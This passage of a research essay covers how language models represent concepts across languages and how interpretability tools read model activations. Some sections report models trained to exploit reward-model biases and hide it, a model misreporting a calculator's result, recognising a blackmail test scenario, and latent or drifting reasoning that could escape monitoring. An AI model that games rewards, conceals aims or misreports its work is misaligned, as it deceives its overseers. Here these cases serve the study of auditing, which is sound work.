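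Patching helped most when the output was in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data (English 50 per cent for most of training, Chinese 3 to 4 per cent, Russian 2 to 3 per cent). Patching also worked less well for rare words, and for the rarest French and Spanish words it produced more errors than normal translation. Many wrong answers were still close in meaning, such as "dress" for "skirt", and wrong words were more often too general than too specific.

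In the last tenth of training, EuroLLM's developers reduced the share of English and added direct translations between many languages, whereas most earlier translations had been to or from English. The model's translation improved, especially for languages with little data. Körner and colleagues suggest that the new translations helped, but the share of high-quality text also rose then, from 9 to 34 per cent, so the cause is uncertain.

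Some of the gains from patching came from a change of word sense rather than better concepts. EuroLLM normally translated French *avocat* as "avocado", but with the averaged states it gave the expected "attorney". This happened because averaging tends to remove what is specific to one language. Averaging is therefore useful for finding common concepts, but it is a poor test of whether a model preserves distinctions that only some languages make.

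Results from two other models suggest that multilingual data drives the process. Apertus-8B, whose training data covers 1,811 languages, already had shared concepts at its first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. OLMo-2-7B was trained on English data that probably included some text in other languages by accident. Patching from other languages worked in OLMo-2 too, but less well than patching from English, especially early in training.

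### Where the overlap comes from

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* tests whether a shared space needs a dominant language. Its researchers trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text. They trained another model on equal amounts of the other four languages. For each feature, they measured how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

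H = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + …)

Here p_1, p_2 and so on are the shares of the feature's activity in each language. The researchers rescaled H so that a feature active in only one language scores 0 and one equally active in all five languages scores 1. A feature equally active in two of the five would score about 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, highest in the middle and lower again at the end. The model without English showed the same pattern, so English is not necessary for sharing. However, a larger share of English increased the overlap between English features and those of other languages, from 77 to 84 per cent. The paper calls the shared space a property of the architecture, which seems too strong, since four-layer models did not show the pattern.

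Models did better in English even when all five languages had equal shares of the training data, partly because the tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments that the first few layers had to reassemble. When the researchers trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the last layers changed most. A model can therefore perform badly in a language because of how it processes input or produces output in that language, even if the concepts it uses in between are shared across languages.

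Separate models can also develop similar representations. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared small models that had each learned from a single language. They gave a German model and an English model translations of the same sentences, then looked for a rotation W that would turn one model's states into the other's:

h_German ≈ W · h_English

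A rotation keeps all lengths and angles, so it works well only if the two sets of states already have much the same shape. Across 36 language pairs, the rotated state for a new sentence was closest to its true translation 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent without the rotation.

The researchers then used the same rotation to patch facts from the English model into the German one. On a prompt about a country's capital, they replaced the German model's state for the country with the English model's rotated state for another country. This made the other country's capital more likely in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent when the replacement state came from the German model itself and about 50 per cent when it was a random vector. Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the prediction, but their measure counts any rise in the other capital's probability, so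 the German model may often have kept its original answer.

The German model's training text contained at most 0.1 per cent English, so it can hardly have learned its concepts by translating from English. Some of the similarity probably arises because people use different languages to describe the same world. The similarity increased with the amount of training data and was weaker between less closely related languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic.

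Distance between languages also seems to matter within a single model. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the representations of Japanese and Korean sentences do not fully merge with those of the other languages in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, although this comes from a two-dimensional projection of a much larger space.

Adding a second language to a model's training changes its concepts to some extent, as well as the words that express them. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares bilingual models with English-only ones. The researchers aligned each pair of models on 3,000 common English words, then examined how 1,000 other English concepts were related to one another. In all 32 comparisons, these relations differed more between a bilingual and an English-only model than between two English-only models with different random starting points. This is evidence against the view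 that all languages lead to one fixed set of concepts, since a second language should then leave the English concepts roughly where they were.

### Models centred on Japanese or Chinese

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison of different training mixes by applying the logit lens to three models with 13 billion parameters. One of them, Swallow, is a version of Llama-2 with further training, mainly in Japanese. The last three columns show which languages appeared in the middle layers on fill-in-the-blank prompts.

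| Model | Training text | Output in Japanese | Output in Chinese | Output in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 90% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2, then 90% Japanese, 10% English | English and Japanese | Mostly English, some Japanese | Mostly English, some Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% English, 50% Japanese | Japanese | Mostly Japanese | Mostly English |

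LLM-jp seems to favour whichever of its two main languages is closer to the output language. This evidence comes from lens readings, and some of the Japanese in them may appear only because the model's vocabulary was designed for Japanese.

The results for Chinese-heavy models are mixed. In *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, the middle layers of Qwen2.5 looked English in 33 of 35 conditions, including eight of the ten with Chinese questions. But the model answered almost none of the Chinese questions correctly, so this may not reflect how it works when it gets the answer right.

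*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B solved maths problems about as accurately, or more accurately, when they wrote out their reasoning in Chinese rather than English. The paper takes this as a sign that Chinese makes up a large part of their training text. The language of written reasoning can depend on the language of the question. In a small sample of answers from HuatuoGPT-o1-72B in *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical models, the reasoning was mainly in Chinese for all 15 answers to Chinese questions and mainly in English for all seven to Thai questions.

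### Keeping to one internal language

*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* finds that models don't always need a stable internal language, but its test is fairly weak. The researchers inserted text about Japanese-, English- or Chinese-speaking regions before each question, filling from 20 to 100 per cent of the maximum input length. They then used the logit lens to measure how unstable the internal language was in the later half of the layers.

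If stability helps, accuracy should fall as instability rises. When the questions and the inserted text were both in English, the correlation was −0.97 for LLM-jp-3, as expected, but +0.98 for Gemma 3. Each correlation comes from only five data points. Longer insertions might also reduce accuracy simply by making the question harder to find. The study could therefore easily have missed a benefit of stability.

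### Forcing the reasoning into another language

Researchers can control the language of written reasoning more directly. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, gave models English questions and started their reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" translated into another language. The models usually continued in that language. A second phrase then prompted them to give the final answer in English.

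In Qwen3-8B, the average state during reasoning differed between languages at every layer examined, including the middle ones. French, German, Spanish and Chinese were relatively close to English, while Hebrew, Bulgarian and Tagalog were further away. This doesn't show that the concepts differed, since the states also contain information about the language itself.

The choice of language also affected the answers. The researchers asked each of 100 open-ended questions 15 times and measured the percentage of answers that were distinct. They also had GPT-4o mini rate the quality of the answers out of 100.

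| Model | Reasoning in English | Average for 14 other languages | A different language each time | Average loss of quality in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 36.0% | 43.7% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2% | 31.5% | 38.0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0% | 40.3% | 46.5% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 38.3% | 46.0% | 52.1% | 2.2 |

Languages whose states were further from English produced more varied answers, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. Xu and Zhang link this to the idea that languages organise concepts differently. But the models may also know the more distant languages less well, and uncertainty could make their answers more varied. The Chinese result fits this second explanation better, because Chinese is very different from English, yet reasoning in it raised the figure for Qwen3-8B only to 29.0 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for Hebrew.

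Mixing languages also widened the spread of answers to questions about cultural values. The spread for Qwen3-8B rose from 40 to 59 on a scale from 0 to 100. For Qwen3-32B, however, asking for novel answers in English widened the spread more than mixing languages did. A wider spread doesn't mean that the answers match what people in different countries believe.

### Concepts that languages divide differently

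All languages could share one space that still organises concepts as English does. Zhong and colleagues tested for this bias by asking, in Japanese, in which month the school year starts in Japan (April). Llama-2 answered correctly, but its later middle layers favoured "nine", for September, and the correct answer appeared only in the layers near the end. Swallow showed "nine" at one layer and LLM-jp not at all. Zhong and colleagues attribute the intermediate error to American culture. But this evidence comes from only one question, and schools in France and China also start in September, so Llama-2 might have been using the most common answer worldwide.

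*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same models produced different stereotypes and sentiments in English and Swahili. The paper concludes that a concept such as "a refugee" depends on the language, rather than being one neutral concept with several names. The evidence comes only from what the models wrote, so it can't rule out a shared concept that later layers combine with associations from each language.

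Hsieh and Lian (2026) argue in *Language Unalignability* that expressions in one language, such as honorifics, do not always have a counterpart in another. In the nine models they studied, the models' states grouped Yami, an Austronesian language, with related languages and others that have little training data. But changing the neurons that seemed specific to a language had no clear advantage over changing random ones, so it is uncertain whether the models use this grouping.

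Their argument affects what should count as neutral. Chinese has separate words for an elder brother (*gēge*) and a younger one (*dìdi*), while English "brother" covers both. A model with the same state for *gēge* and "brother" would lose the information about age. A neutral model should therefore have the same state for two expressions only when they mean the same thing, and should preserve a distinction equally well whether or not English makes it.

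The proposed test with the Italian and Russian words for light and dark blue covers half of this definition. It should be compared with a test of a distinction that English makes and some other languages don't. English and German have separate words for fingers and toes, while Spanish uses *dedo* for both. Researchers could patch the state for "toe" into a prompt with German output, then compare how often the model outputs the right word in the two tests. They would need many pairs of words, matched for how common the words are and how well the model performs in the languages. If the model reliably preserved the distinctions English makes but often lost those English lacks, its shared space would be biased towards English, even if the logit lens never showed an English word.

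Nobody seems to have run this comparison. The closest evidence is the gender feature that Brinkmann and colleagues found, since English nouns have no gender. But gender is marked throughout French and German text, so a model has far more chances to learn it than to learn a distinction between two uncommon nouns.

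## What turning activations into words can and cannot show

A Chinese sentence might report that an elder brother (*gēge*) hit a younger one (*dìdi*). What a researcher would need in order to read a model's state at the end of that sentence depends on the form of the state:

| Form of the state | What could read it | What a list of single English words would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered English words | A word list | Nothing |
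| Shared concepts | A translation of each concept | The brothers' ages, if both concepts come out as "brother" |
| Sentence-like | A reader that recovers roles | Who hit whom |
| No common format | A separate probe for each question | Anything that has no word of its own |

A word list loses more information about roles as sentences get longer. If n different things fill n roles, a correct list is compatible with n! arrangements, which is 2 for two brothers and 24 for four people. Anyone who turns the list back into a sentence has to choose one arrangement, and will probably choose the most plausible.

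A decoder that has learned to write English sentences will write them whatever form the activations take, so its output is no evidence that the model represents meaning in English or in sentences. The decoder can also write a fluent sentence that the activations don't support, and how often this happens depends on what it learned to do.

### Lists of words

The Jacobian lens ranks words by a state's average effect on what the model writes, so it needs no training on labelled concepts. One good test is to apply it to models that researchers have given hidden aims. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to a model that had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models (systems that score answers during training) and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start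 of the model's answers, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, or when they used the logit lens on the misaligned model.

The two words are consistent with several explanations, including that the model tries to avoid biased rewards. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related. The lens only lists words, so whoever interprets the list has to supply the connections and may get them wrong.

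Several items on a long list can also belong to the same thought. The J-space seems to hold about 25 active concepts at a time, but Dehaene and Naccache point out that many of them overlap and may describe one object or scene. Later analyses found about six coherent ideas across all the layers, and only one or two in each layer.

A lens word can also name a concept even when the word's vector isn't the one the model computes with. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens vectors of two concepts, such as France and China, and checked whether the answer changed to match. According to *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, this worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for facts about countries, but none of 48 worked for relations between numbers.

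### Words that have no token

The lens can show only concepts that have their own token. When Claude read a scenario involving blackmail, the top entries included the fragments "black" and "ext". For photosynthesis, the closest entry was "phot".

A model can nevertheless have a single state for a word it reads in pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, artificially split English words that have their own token in Llama-2-7B, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They compared the state at the last fragment, near the end of the network, with the state for the whole word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or". For the fifth of words that the model rebuilt best, its top next-token prediction after the fragments matched its prediction after the whole word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the worst fifth.

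Most of the rebuilding starts in the second layer. Attention brings a weak signal from the first fragment to the last, and the rest of the layer combines it with the fragment already there. So a researcher who reads the state at the first fragment, "po", will not find "poor". But the method needs a whole-word token for comparison, so it can't test words without one, which are the words a lens can't name.

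Gurnee and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that end just before the word would appear. The word's vector is roughly the difference between the model's average state at the end of those passages and the average for other words. The researchers tested the lens on 126 questions that depend on an unstated intermediate concept, such as photosynthesis. The Jacobian lens found the concept much less often when its name had more tokens, while the template lens did about equally well at all lengths. Using the vectors to edit the model's internal state also changed its answers. When the researchers replaced the Tchaikovsky vector with the Beethoven vector, Claude said the composer of *Swan Lake* was German.

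The template lens still requires researchers to choose the words in advance. Like the tuned lens, it also sometimes shows the model's final answer too early, probably because each word's vector comes from contexts where the model is about to output that word.

A second extension, the "oracle lens", generates short phrases. When a user mentioned a dangerous dose of a painkiller, it produced "this dosage be toxic", and for the blackmail scenario, "blackmail him by revealing". The second phrase conveys something about who does what, which a word list can't. But after a rescaling, the phrases together explained only 31 per cent of the variation in the states.

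When the lens shows no recognisable word for a concept, the model may still have the concept but lack a token for it. Nanda and his colleagues found Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" when they applied the lens to Qwen. If Qwen's vocabulary had lacked those tokens, the lens might have shown nothing recognisable, even if the model had the same concept.

### Labels for sparse autoencoder features

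A sparse autoencoder learns its own features, so it doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary. After training, a person or a language model usually names each feature by looking at the passages where it is most active and describing what they have in common. Because the naming happens after training, the training doesn't reward correct names.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature in Claude that is easy to mislabel from the passages that activate it most. Those passages covered neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and a measurement of the Hubble constant, which suggests the label "technical exposition". However, the Jacobian lens, applied to the feature's vector, showed "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the passages turned out to include hoaxes and April Fools' papers. The feature was also active on the blackmail scenario, an artificial test. When the researchers suppressed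 the feature, the model remarked that the scenario was a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. This supports a label such as "fake" or "suspicious", because "technical exposition" gives no reason to expect that effect.

But lens words can't label every feature. At most about 15 per cent of the features had a sharp readout of this kind, after excluding those that simply promote the next token. For many others, such as one for the first digit of a page range in a citation, the top words were unrelated to the feature's apparent meaning.

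*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead trains a language model to write a label from the feature's vector alone, so misleading example passages can't directly affect a new label. The label can still be wrong, because the language model has learned what labels usually look like and can produce a plausible one for a feature it has misread. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that even a label that performs well may fail on different data.

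### Decoders that answer questions

LatentQA is a method for training a language model to take another model's states as input and answer questions about them. The training examples need known answers. For instance, a state might come from a conversation with hidden instructions, and the question might ask what the instructions were. Training then raises the probability of the correct answer a, given the state h and the question q:

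loss = −log P(a | h, q)

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such decoders on a wider mix of tasks, including classifying states and predicting nearby text, then tested them on states quite unlike those in training. In one test, a model had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word ("tree") without saying it. The decoder identified both the game and the word. Even narrowly trained decoders often generalised well, and each additional kind of training data improved the results.

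The formula doesn't determine where the answer comes from. Suppose a text mentions croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and someone asks the decoder which country the model is thinking of. The decoder might find "France" in the state, or it might recover the words "croissants" and "Louvre" from the state and work out the country itself, even if the model never did. Both routes give the right answer and the same loss. Researchers call the second route text inversion, and according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), it makes these decoders hard to evaluate.

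One control is to give the decoder the model's input text instead of its activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) did this and found that, for some tasks, the activations added nothing. High accuracy on those tasks therefore isn't evidence that the decoder gets information from the activations that it couldn't get from the text.

For other tasks, text inversion can't be the whole explanation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three versions of the same model, each trained to hint at a different secret word, and gave them identical text. A decoder trained only on the original model produced a different answer for each version. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the states. This is good evidence for what the decoder says about the secret word, but not for everything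 else it writes about the same state.

### Descriptions that another model can turn back into states

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to read. One copy, the verbalizer V, turns a state into a description. The other, the reconstructor R, turns the description back into a state. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two states:

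loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This rewards descriptions that identify the state, whether or not they are true. If V wrote "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat, and R learned the same code, the loss would be just as low. To avoid such private codes, the researchers first train both copies on Claude's summaries of the text that led to each state. They then penalise V for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. The reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the states after training on the summaries alone, and 60 to 80 per cent by the end of training.

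False details can survive this training. If R's output doesn't depend on which king a description names, training doesn't penalize naming the wrong one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such errors. For example, the verbalizer might wrongly describe a text about a historical dynasty as mentioning a particular king. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

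*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same states. Chalnev concluded that the 95.7 per cent figure mostly showed that the loop between the two models worked. That seems right, because choosing among 1,000 candidates takes only about 10 bits of information, which a paragraph can supply in a few correct words even if the rest is wrong.

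*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that the descriptions are useful. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen did better with descriptions of a few of its own states than with the text itself. Its states apparently contained information that it couldn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. For questions like these, an auditor might learn more by having a better model read the transcript.

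The descriptions were less useful for finding the cause of an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the error, and had another model try to judge from the description whether it had. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suggest that a state may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

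More training can make the descriptions worse. They became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem, even as the reconstructions kept improving. A description can help the reconstructor by repeating the original text, but an auditor learns nothing new from it. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training reduced false ones, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague.

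The choice of state matters too. Some secret words were easier to recover from early layers than from the layer on which the autoencoder had trained, and they appeared mostly at the start of the model's turn. Signs that the model had made something up were spread over the whole invented passage, so averaging several states helped to find them. A description might lack such signs only because the researcher chose the wrong layer or position.

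### An audit with different readers

Gurnee and colleagues compared three of these readers in an appendix. An AI investigator received transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and a set of questions about what the model had been thinking. It could request a readout at any token. The readout was either a description from a natural language autoencoder, a set of sparse autoencoder features or the top 25 words from the Jacobian lens. Another model scored the investigator's answers out of ten, with half the points for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence. The test covered 18 claims about six transcripts.

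With the lens, the investigator did about as well as with the descriptions on four transcripts. In these, the model planned a rhyme, recognised a test, misreported a calculator's result or kept writing an answer it knew was wrong. The lens also did slightly better overall than the sparse autoencoder features. But on the other two transcripts it did much worse than the descriptions:

| Transcript | Score with the lens | Score with the descriptions |
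|---|---|---|
| A reward function pays for even numbers, a user asks for an odd one, and the model answers 42 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| The model answers an English message in Russian | 6.0 | 9.9 |

One question about the first transcript was whether the model both registered that its answer achieved a hidden goal and suspected a test. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". The investigator called its evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive" and lost points for that. We would expect this kind of failure if the relevant thought has structure, because separate words don't show who wants what or whether the model believes it.

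But the reference answers came from earlier work with the descriptions, so the scoring method favours the descriptions. If a description had invented the hidden goal, the investigator using the lens would have lost points for being rightly cautious.

According to the descriptions, the model took the user for a Russian speaker before the message mentioned vodka, while the lens showed no Russian words that early. Some independent evidence bears on this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so something other than the vodka was enough to trigger the Russian answer. They also found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in other languages. The champagne result fits the descriptions but doesn't confirm that the model had formed a belief about the user.

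The lens might also have done better if the comparison hadn't limited it to one layer. In a separate test, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over many layers and scored states by how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over unrelated words. They compared random pairs of states, one that the descriptions had flagged as showing awareness of a test and one that they hadn't, and the flagged state scored higher about 85 per cent of the time. The average score also fell in all 11 sets of test prompts when researchers rewrote them to look more like real use. This second result is more informative because it doesn't assume that the descriptions are right.

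### Chalmers's thought log

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that interpretability should aim to identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be cooler or thinking there is a 70 per cent chance of rain. The long-term challenge he sets is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of all the system's relevant attitudes.

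An entry in such a log would need a proposition and an attitude towards it. Word lists and feature labels mostly supply neither, because a label such as "Russian" isn't something a model can believe. Propositional probes recover simple propositions, such as that Greg is a nurse, but only of the kinds their designers chose. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder look much more like log entries. But even an accurate description that mentions a Russian user may not show whether the model believes the user is Russian, suspects it or is only considering it.

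One objection is that a log of represented attitudes would be incomplete. Like Dennett's chess program, a language model could follow a rule that it doesn't represent, such as favouring answers that please the user. Fodor wouldn't count this as a belief, but an auditor would want to know about it. The difficulty of identifying misleading hints suggests that the model's internal states may not reveal such a rule.

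Models may also have no beliefs at all. A researcher could still use the log to summarise how the model will behave, but they would then test each entry against the model's behaviour, and a sentence in the log wouldn't imply that the model contains a sentence. It also wouldn't imply this if models have beliefs but store them on curves or in some other form. So a successful thought log wouldn't show that models have a language of thought.

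### A worked reading

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They turned the model's activations at the line break into a written description. It referred to a humorous verse about a rabbit, quoted a line about a white jacket, and gave "rabbit" as the last word before the line break.

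The description suggests that the model has already planned its rhyme, but this is still only a hypothesis. Two details in the description are false, since the prompt's last word was "it" and the prompt didn't mention a jacket. The prompt also doesn't contain "rabbit", so the verbalizer didn't simply copy the word. Perhaps the planned word was so prominent in the state that the verbalizer described it as a word from the prompt.

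The verbalizer could also have guessed the rhyme from the text. Anyone asked for a funny rhyme with "grab it" in a poem about a carrot might think of a rabbit. If a language model makes the same guess from the text alone, the description is little evidence of a plan. A better test would inject a vector for a different rhyme into the state and leave the text unchanged. If the new rhyme then appeared in the description, that would show the verbalizer can read such a plan. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a related check. It keeps the candidate phrases the same and changes the state, which should change how the phrases are ranked.

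To test whether the model uses the plan, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into states, and added the difference between the two to the model's state at the line break. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd. The experiment still supports the claim that something in the state at the line break influences the rhyme, and that the description captured part of it.

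The edit doesn't confirm the whole description. To test the detail about the white jacket, researchers could change only that sentence and repeat the procedure. If the output stayed the same, there would be no reason to think that the model was using a thought about a white jacket. A random vector of the same length would be a useful control, since any large enough change to the activations might disrupt the rhyme, although a random one would be unlikely to make the model mention a mouse.

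A plan should also shape the words before the rhyme. *J-Space* describes an experiment in which replacing "fight" with "light" in Claude's state changed "coming fight" to "morning light". The earlier word changed to suit the new ending, which is better evidence of planning than a change in the last word alone. The mouse couplet also had a new adjective ("ferocious" instead of "starving"), but a single example could be chance.

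None of this shows that Claude generally thinks in English. "Rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" only in English, so a plan for this couplet has to include the English word, even if the model's concept of a rabbit is language-neutral. This evidence also doesn't show that the plan has the structure of a sentence, because every edit replaced words. A test of structure would keep the words and change their roles, for instance by changing "a rabbit chasing a mouse" to "a mouse chasing a rabbit" in the description. If the model's next line also reversed the chase, the reader would have recovered more than a list of words.

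## Whether models will keep reasoning in representations close to words

Lenses and decoders work as well as they do because models seem to represent many intermediate results, such as a planned rhyme, in directions close to those for words. The transformer architecture doesn't require this, since the middle layers could use directions unrelated to the output vocabulary as long as the last layers converted them into words. Whether future models stay readable therefore depends on what keeps these representations close to words, and on whether new kinds of training remove that cause.

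### Why states line up with words

Nanda, in Dehaene and colleagues, offers an explanation with four steps:

1. A model that solves a problem in stages needs intermediate results. To compute (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down, it needs a 7, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, and the residual stream has to carry it between layers.
2. Many circuits may produce or use the same result, so it is efficient to give it one consistent direction.
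3. Many of the concepts a model needs correspond to tokens.
4. Circuits could agree on any direction for a concept, but training tends to settle on one near the concept's row in W_U.

There is good evidence that models store intermediate results. When Claude did multi-step arithmetic, the results appeared in successive bands of layers, in the order of the calculation. Vectors that the researchers computed without the Jacobian lens worked in the same bands. But the argument that a concept has a consistent direction applies only to concepts with many uses, and these concepts match tokens only loosely. For example, many models split numbers into digits, so "twenty-two" has no token of its own but probably has a direction.

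The claim about W_U is the least obvious. Models use almost any concept partly to mention it, now or later in the text, and they score words with the same matrix, W_U, at every position. Training on these mentions therefore keeps pulling the concept's direction towards the same row of W_U, the one for its word. Suppose each training example moves the direction for "basketball" by 0.1 towards that row and by 1 in some random direction. After n examples, the movements towards the row add up to 0.1n, while the random ones mostly cancel and reach only about √n. After 100 examples, both are about 10, and the cosine with the row is about 0.7. After 10,000, they are about 1,000 and 100, and the cosine is above 0.99.

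This only works if the other movements are random. If some circuits consistently pulled "basketball" in another direction by 0.2, that direction would dominate. The measurements suggest a partial match at best. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer, and BLOOM's shared middle states mostly did not resemble words. Nanda presents the argument as a best guess and allows that models could work in other ways.

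If he is right, the words a model outputs most often have the most influence on how it represents concepts. A model trained mainly on English would represent a concept close to its English word, even if it uses the same concept for French prompts. The weak version of the claim that "the model thinks in English" could then be true as a by-product of how circuits come to use the same directions.

### Reasoning without words between the steps

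Most models that reason at length do so in writing, and must choose each token from their vocabulary. *worries about latent reasoning in llms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes why skipping this step is tempting. Every useful token needs "glue tokens" such as "the" and "is", and some thoughts may not fit into words at all. A choice among 32,000 tokens conveys at most 15 bits. An internal state of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, although a network could use only part of that capacity.

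Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, the method from which much of this research starts. It changes what the model receives as its next input:

written reasoning: next input = the embedding of the word chosen from softmax(W_U · h)
latent reasoning: next input = h

The model reads a question as usual, and a marker then switches it to latent mode. It uses its final-layer state at that position, rather than a chosen word, as the input at the next position, which produces another state. After a fixed number of rounds (six in the maths task), a second marker ends latent mode and the model writes its answer. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that a vector not limited to one word could represent several possible next steps at once.

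Hao and colleagues trained Coconut on written solutions. They replaced the first step with vectors, then the first two, and so on, and scored the model only on the words that remained. So the vectors had to help predict the rest of the solution, but they did not have to encode the sentences they replaced. The table shows results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

| Method | School maths problems | ProsQA logic puzzles |
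|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the gradual replacement | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Gradual replacement, but no vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Without written solutions to guide it, the model learned nothing useful to do with the vectors.

Hao and colleagues interpret the logic results as a search through several paths at once. When they made the model switch to words after its first vector in one puzzle, it gave the most likely option a probability of only 0.33. After the second vector, it gave 0.87 to an option on a different path. But the last row of the table suggests that most of the gain came from the training schedule. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) supports this explanation. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut latent reasoning short on logic puzzles, the models rarely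 needed any of the vectors. They also trained models that could answer immediately, after reasoning in writing, or after reasoning in vectors, so that all three modes had the same training. On the logic puzzles, the vectors made almost no difference compared with immediate answers.

### Reading the vectors

The models did rely on their vectors for maths problems, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to interpret the vectors on those problems. They studied Coconut and CODI, a related method that trains a model to reason with vectors alongside one that reasons in writing. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When they multiplied Coconut's vectors by the unembedding matrix, the top token was "30" for one vector, "40" for a later one and "70" for the last.

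To check this at scale, they searched the top ten tokens of each vector for the numbers in a known solution, and required the inputs to each step to appear before its result. They found a complete solution in 65 to 93 per cent of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. This is better evidence about which numbers the model computes than about how it combines them. For problems without a known solution, they developed a method that proposes steps and tests whether the readout changes as expected when the prompt changes. This method found a verified solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, which seriously limits its use for finding out why a model went wrong.

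*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that latent vectors closely match the states for written reasoning steps, and that a linear probe can recover the written steps from them. The paper calls the vectors "faithful" encodings of the reasoning, but a probe can't show that. The number of steps may also matter, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a study by Liang and Pan that found intermediate results in latent vectors for tasks with fewer than three steps.

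Current latent reasoning is therefore fairly readable, at least when it succeeds. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models were GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, all trained on written solutions. Latent reasoning in such models should be the most likely to stay close to words.

### When written reasoning drifts

Written reasoning can also become harder to read. Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer and ignores the words before it. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, collect examples of what they call language drift:

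- A Claude model's style can produce "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" for "Only owners can merge".
- DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing made its reasoning easier to read but reduced its performance. Sullivan and Koller doubt that this is always drift, since bilingual people also switch languages.
- A small Llama model that they trained confused the cost of a dog, which the problem didn't mention, with the cost of grooming it.
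- During an evaluation of GPT-5 by the research organisation METR, its reasoning included lines such as "Ear illusions."

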